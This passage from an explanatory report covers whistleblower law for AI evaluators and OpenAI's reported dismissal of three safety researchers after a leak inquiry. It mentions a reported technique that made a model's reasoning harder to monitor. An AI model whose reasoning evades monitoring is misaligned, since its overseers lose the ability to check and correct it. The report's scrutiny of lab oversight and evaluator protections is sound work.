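| AIWI, another non-profit or a journalist | No | Generally not |

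A 2016 federal law separately protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or an American government official, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover reports to a European regulator or reports of a danger that breaks no law. The evaluator should ask a lawyer before choosing a recipient or copying documents.

Under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, an evaluator in Dublin can go to a competent authority without reporting internally first. Unlike SB 53, the Directive also explicitly protects public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public.

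### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after an investigation involving their contact with outsiders. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the evaluation group OpenAI had brought in to examine it.

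On 1 September, The Information reported that a new technique in OpenAI's Astra model made its reasoning harder to monitor, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, describes how security staff called in the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher working with METR, of the leak and asked to see their Signal chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had set messages with him to disappear. OpenAI fired all three a week later. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information.

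In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it had fired of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*). On 9 October, the company added that it had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). OpenAI also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose specifics (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

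The researchers reject this account. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter dated the day before OpenAI's second statement, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of the leak and say they don't believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing material and checked with his managers. Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

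Neither side has published evidence that would settle why OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports Balesni's belief that they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, which would be retaliation. If they disclosed secrets without permission, as OpenAI alleges, the company had a different reason for dismissing them, even if their safety work was valuable.

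The case shows that outside contact can be risky even for someone whose job involves it. Korbak was supposed to talk to METR, but says OpenAI told him he had breached its trust by using unsanctioned channels. The company's spokeswoman confirmed that OpenAI had not approved Signal, but said using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Signal's encryption couldn't hide the chats from someone holding an unlocked phone. Disappearing messages removed the text but left the setting visible, and Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI's leaders cited that setting as a reason for dismissing them. An evaluator who uses an outside channel should avoid keeping a receipt or a chat with an adviser on a phone that the employer might ask to inspect, and should get legal advice before unlocking the phone.

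The case doesn't show whether OpenAI can identify someone who uses an anonymous channel. None of these accounts mentions the three using the Integrity Line, Third Opinion, Psst or a government portal. They had raised concerns under their own names, and OpenAI already knew that Korbak was in contact with METR. An anonymous channel would also have been a poor substitute for their work, which depended on months of discussion with people who knew who they were.

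Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. He is a party to the dispute, but uncertainty about the rules could easily have that effect. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers at the company.

Clear rules for outside contact would reduce the uncertainty. Under an agreement that Anthropic announced in October, METR's staff get much the same access to Anthropic's systems as employees, and employees should share information with them except in categories such as model architectures. OpenAI has run a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. An evaluator could tell an embedded METR researcher about the missing test without guessing whether the conversation was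 allowed. But METR is not among the recipients listed in SB 53, so the evaluator might still need to report the concern to a manager or the attorney general to be protected by the law.
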